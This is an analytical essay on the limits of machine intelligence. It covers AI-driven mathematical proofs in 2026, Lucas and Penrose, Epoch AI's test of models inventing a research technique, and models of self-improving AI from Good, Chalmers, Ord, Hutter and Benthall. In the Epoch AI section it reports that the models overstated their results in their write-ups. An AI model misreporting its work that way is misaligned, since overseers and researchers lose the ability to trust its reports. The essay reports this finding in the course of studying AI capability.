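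The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Such formulas stretch or squeeze space around each point by a factor called the Jacobian determinant. According to the conjecture, if this factor is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other formulas of the same kind can undo the transformation. A counterexample found by July with Anthropic's model Fable shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Computing the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output is enough to confirm a counterexample.

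The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. If so, the machine had an advantage beyond trying more possibilities per second. People could have understood the counterexample at any time since 1939, but nobody had found it.

The Navier–Stokes result looks more like collective superintelligence. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year. If a large enough team of mathematicians could have done the same in a few years, the result mainly shows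 the value of working fast and in large numbers.

Credit for the Navier–Stokes idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had already begun. That would still be impressive, but it would be weaker evidence of original thinking.

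The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years when Alpöge published a proof on 20 November. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, steering the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The next day, two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it was correct.

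This is the hardest of the four cases for anyone who thinks people can follow whatever machines discover. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all the arguments. He tried to produce a readable version but gave up after it passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

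Deutsch could answer that length is only a matter of speed and memory, and that somebody may find a much shorter proof. Both points are fair. Mathematicians have often simplified proofs, and researchers are already working on shorter explanations of this one. For now, though, people know the hypothesis is true mostly because they trust Lean, a program with a small set of rules that they understand. The Lean experts also confirmed that the proof was of the original hypothesis and used no extra assumptions, checks that take far less work than following the argument.

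### What the proofs mean for Lucas and Penrose

None of these results refutes Lucas, because his argument is compatible with machines outdoing people on everything except their own Gödel statements. Lean's axioms and rules also form a formal system, so Lean has its own Gödel statement.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens the idea that people simply see which systems are consistent. Koellner's hard example was arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. Mathematicians now know that this system is consistent, but only because of a proof that a machine largely wrote.

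Penrose's position has weakened more. He conceded that an algorithm whose soundness nobody could recognise might underlie human mathematics, but thought it far-fetched that natural selection would have produced one. Training has now produced programs that do advanced mathematics by methods nobody designed. These programs make mistakes that Lean has to filter out, so they aren't the sound algorithm Penrose had in mind. But they show that a blind process of adjustment can produce general mathematical ability without anyone understanding how it works, which makes it easier to believe that evolution did something similar.

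### Solving problems and understanding them

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on 11 September, between the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann proof. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that using famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

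Famous problems became famous partly because mathematicians expected that solving them would require new ideas. A proof that nobody can read solves the problem without giving mathematicians those ideas, at least until somebody explains it. This doesn't make the machines any less capable, since they did what the best mathematicians had tried and failed to do. But it does make a count of solved problems an incomplete measure of mathematical intelligence, and Deutsch, who thinks creating explanations is what matters, would presumably agree.

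The evidence on whether the machines had new ideas is mixed. The mathematician Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many things that "people had toyed with" but might have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Combining familiar ideas in a way nobody else had managed is also much of what people mean by brilliance. Keating's first impression of the proof of the full hypothesis was that it was completely different.

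Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a stricter standard called the "Einstein test" (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*). A machine would get only the evidence available to Einstein and would have to rediscover relativity. Hassabis is looking for a new concept that doesn't just extrapolate from existing knowledge. In June 2026, the expected answer to whether current models could pass was "probably not".

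The Einstein test is hard to run fairly. Any model trained on modern physics has the answer in its training data, while one trained only on texts from before Einstein's discovery would have far less to learn from and might fail for that reason alone. Failing the test also wouldn't show that a machine was less intelligent than people in general, since almost no physicist of Einstein's time would have passed it.

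### Inventing a research method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a more modest test of originality in October 2026. It asked whether models could invent a machine learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models worked on their own and ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

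OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human technique had raised a test score from 40 to 60, for example, the models would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human result, even though they already had information about the technique.

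The models that fell so far short here belong to the same generation as those that settled famous conjectures. One likely reason for the difference is that Lean checks proofs exactly, so thousands of agents can fail with little harm as long as one succeeds. In machine learning, every idea needs an experiment, the results are noisy, and researchers have to judge which ideas deserve more of the budget. That judgement is part of intelligence, and mathematics with an automatic checker requires less of it.

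The test compared the models with a single successful method, and Epoch AI calls the results early. Most human researchers wouldn't have matched a strong published paper on demand either. A fairer way to measure the gap would be to give people the same question, budget and deadline, and count how many did better than 15%.

Other measurements show models doing a growing share of ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%), and OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

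These figures fit Bostrom's speed and collective forms better than his quality form. Many agents can quickly finish a large number of well-defined tasks, while people choose most of the questions and judge the answers. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Its range for the rate was 1.3 to 3 times, and the public version of its report leaves out much of the evidence for the 80% figure. Machines can evidently speed up research a great deal before they can match the best human ideas on their own.

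## What a limit would mean for self-improving machines

If each generation of machines helps build a better one, machine intelligence might far exceed the human level. A limit would stop that process at some point, which could be just above the human level or far beyond it.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument for a long climb:

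1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, so an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

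The argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but it doesn't establish how much better. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning more carefully. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

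1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line assumes that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way.

Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can easily improve. Machine learning is such a method, because engineers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly one, because a more faithful copy wouldn't be any cleverer.

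The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If AI++ required 100 times human intelligence and each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough.

### Structural obstacles

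Chalmers considers several reasons why self-improving machines might not far surpass human intelligence, even if nobody tried to stop them. One is that people may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. He accepts that physics and the principles of computation may impose a limit, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. Another is that people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He doubts this because people can already write programs and simulate physical systems.

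He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he replies that small differences in design ability can produce large differences in what gets designed. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, and an average person would have designed nothing comparable.

The Turing example is weak evidence because it compares two people working on an unsolved problem. It doesn't show that the next problem will be as easy for a slightly cleverer designer. Design ability may also lag behind other kinds of intelligence, as it did in Epoch AI's research test.

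In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. The teacher imagined a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so Good's conclusion depends on facts about machines, namely how much each improvement helps with the next and how much improvement is possible.

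### A simple model of growth

Suppose improvement comes in rounds of equal length, and the first round doubles the machines' capability. After that, each doubling yields r doublings in the next round. If r is 2, the first four rounds bring 1, 2, 4 and 8 doublings. If r is 0.5, the first three bring 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose also that capability can't exceed a maximum of either 1,000 times the starting level (about 10 doublings) or 10¹² times (about 40 doublings).

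| r | Growth | Round that reaches a maximum of 1,000 | Round that reaches a maximum of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slows and stalls at 4 times the start | Never | Never |
| 0.8 | Slows and stalls at 32 times the start | Never | Never |
| 1 | Steady | 10 | 40 |
| 1.5 | Accelerates | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | Accelerates | 4 | 6 |

Whether growth accelerates depends on r, and the maximum matters only if growth gets that far. If r is 2, raising the maximum a billionfold lets growth continue for only two more rounds. If r is 0.5, the machines stall at 4 times their starting level, however high the maximum is. So a proof that intelligence has a limit doesn't show that growth will stop early, and growth may never reach a very distant limit.

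The model is crude. In reality r would probably fall as the machines neared the maximum, so growth would level off gradually. Human researchers would also keep working if r were below 1, so progress would continue after machine-driven growth stalled.

### How long each round takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that when AI improves AI, the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, matters as much as the gains. If every generation takes the same time, capability can grow extremely fast but can't reach infinity by any fixed date, because only finitely many improvements fit in before then.

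Generations could get shorter, though. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs working as researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If speed could increase at most 1,000-fold, growth would end about a day and a half before the four years were up. If it could increase at most 10¹²-fold, growth would end about a ten-thousandth of a second before, and the last doubling would take about the same time.

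Ord expects generation time, the time each round of self-improvement takes, to have a minimum because some steps, such as making chips, can't be sped up indefinitely. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of the whole system and the gains soon run out. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up until generation time reached its minimum, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off at a ceiling.

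A minimum doubling time would change the timing more than the outcome. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than a week, the first seven would take just under four years, and each later one would take a week. The machines would reach a maximum of 1,000 times their starting level three weeks after the seventh doubling, or a maximum of 10¹² times that level after 33 weeks.

Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

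### Whether a bounded explosion is still an explosion

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers an upper bound on intelligence because Hutter's own measure has one, the score of AIXI. At face value, Hutter says, a bound makes an explosion impossible. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, players would soon learn a perfect strategy, and extra speed would then gain them nothing. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computing it is infeasible, so players could keep getting closer to it without reaching it.

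How dramatic progress toward a limit looks depends on the scale. Suppose perfect play scores I = 1 and programs improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and scores grow without bound as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a program scoring 0.999 is only slightly better than one scoring 0.99.

The other scale can be more useful in practice. A machine that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. Ord makes the related point that the average time a machine works before it fails can rise to infinity while its success rate only reaches 100%. A machine with a perfect record on one kind of task may still lack other abilities.

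Hutter doubts that people are near the upper bound on intelligence, but admits that he can't rule it out. His main reason is that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and not merely faster. He sees no good argument that the scale should end with us.

He also asks what an intelligence explosion would look like from inside and outside. If a simulated society and its simulated surroundings sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. People outside could record events and replay them in slow motion until their equipment became too slow to keep up. After that, they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Possibly neither group would ever observe an intelligence explosion.

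Chalmers thinks both the inhabitants and the outsiders would notice more than that. Some processes inside would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare their own speed with those, and better algorithms would change what they could do as well as how fast they did it. Hutter notes that if intelligence has a bound and people are not far below it, outsiders watching a slowed replay could understand what was going on. If people are far below it, slowing the replay wouldn't help them much.

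### Whether better algorithms run out of data

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) points out that resistance may rise too. Suppose effort equals intelligence, I, and resistance equals I + 1. When I is 1, 10 and 100, the rate of growth is 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99. The rate approaches 1, so growth becomes nearly linear instead of exponential.

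Benthall argues that resistance does rise for prediction, which most other abilities depend on. He models a predictor with Bayes' theorem,

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where P(H) is the prior, the probability that the predictor gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the data D, and P(H | D) is the probability it should give afterwards. He lists the ways in which such a predictor could improve.

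| Improvement | Benthall's reason that it runs out |
|---|---|
| Applying the formula more accurately | Nothing is more accurate than a perfect calculation |
| Applying it faster | Hardware sets a maximum speed |
| Starting with a better prior | The prior is by definition whatever the predictor didn't learn from data, so it can't improve it intelligently |
| Getting better data | No known bound, but the predictor has to get the data from the world |

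On this account, a machine that only rewrote its own software would soon stop improving. To keep improving, it would need faster hardware and better data, and both might become harder to find. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data, though he concedes that the argument isn't decisive.

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* objected that a limit on algorithmic improvement doesn't matter if it lies far above human intelligence. To prevent an explosion, resistance to further improvement would have to rise at least as fast as intelligence just above the human level, and Benthall gives little evidence that it does. One commenter added that if reasoning were only Bayes' theorem, people with the same data would differ only in speed. But much of the skill lies in finding good approximations with limited memory and data.

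That objection seems right. Exact updating of a large web of beliefs is NP-hard, so every real mind works with approximations and may have a lot of room to improve them. Engineers have also built better starting assumptions into machines, such as image-recognition networks, without waiting for the machines to learn them. In Google DeepMind's cyclone model, better methods got more out of coarser data.

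Benthall's point about data is stronger in fields where results come slowly. A machine designing medicines has to wait for trials, while a machine proving theorems can check its work in Lean and try again at once. Ord likewise expects that AI's progress might level off in fields with no clean way to check results. Self-improving machines could then far surpass people in mathematics and programming while advancing much more slowly in other fields.

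### How much room software has

Some researchers expect r to be above 1, at least for a while. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Such an explosion would not need new chips, because it would come from using existing ones better.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far software could improve before reaching its effective limits. They asked various people how much more efficient than the brain software could become, then had others review the answers. One reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements might be possible, so they allowed for those too. In a later discussion, one of the two researchers called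 the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their model. That description is fair, since the estimates are guesses collected in interviews, and how far software could improve remains largely uncertain.

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, gives a rough check on the two maximums in the growth model. Suppose the machines start out needing that much computation and improve only in efficiency. After a 1,000-fold gain, a single B200 chip could do the work of about 2,000 people. After a 10¹²-fold gain, human-level thought would need only about 1,000 operations a second, roughly what a computer of the early 1950s could do. That is hard to believe, so a gain as large as 10¹² would have to come from less efficient starting points, better hardware or more intelligent systems,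 rather than from copies of a human mind that use less computation.

Software may also stop improving well below its theoretical best. Ord lists limits that self-improvement could reach first, including those of silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and the AI that starts the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

Early measurements cannot settle the matter either. If some measure of AI grew by 10%, 20% and then 30% in successive months, growth would be accelerating, but Ord shows that the same figures are consistent with many different futures. The result depends on how returns change at levels of capability that nobody has observed yet.

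### What the earlier limits imply

Some of the earlier arguments imply that self-improvement could never begin. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, nobody can build a human-level AI that could then improve itself. Wang's 2011 comment that AI can solve only problems people have already solved would also rule out runaway self-improvement, but the mathematical results of 2026 contradict it. Penrose's argument is less of an obstacle, since it allows for a machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

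Wiedermann's computability limit would hardly affect self-improvement, because machines could far outdo people without exceeding it. Chalmers makes the same point in reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who argued that ordinary computers could never create machines with super-Turing powers.

Intractability would reduce the returns from improvement more than it would lower the maximum ability a machine could reach. For the two earlier systems that chose among combinations at 10¹⁸ steps a second, a computer 10¹² times faster would raise the exhaustive system from about 60 choices to about 100, and the selective one from about 435 to about 725. Self-improving machines would therefore gain much less from raw speed on such problems than the growth model suggests, and would depend on better methods, which may get harder to find.

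Physical limits leave the most room for improvement. Lloyd's estimate of how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute is about 83 doublings above Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. New hardware takes much longer to build than new software, and engineers may never get near Lloyd's figure, but the physical limit is too high to explain why growth would stop near the human level.

The limits on prediction vary by task. A machine could stop improving at long-range weather forecasts, and perhaps at geopolitical ones, but keep improving at chip design, where it can simulate a circuit, measure the result and correct its mistakes.
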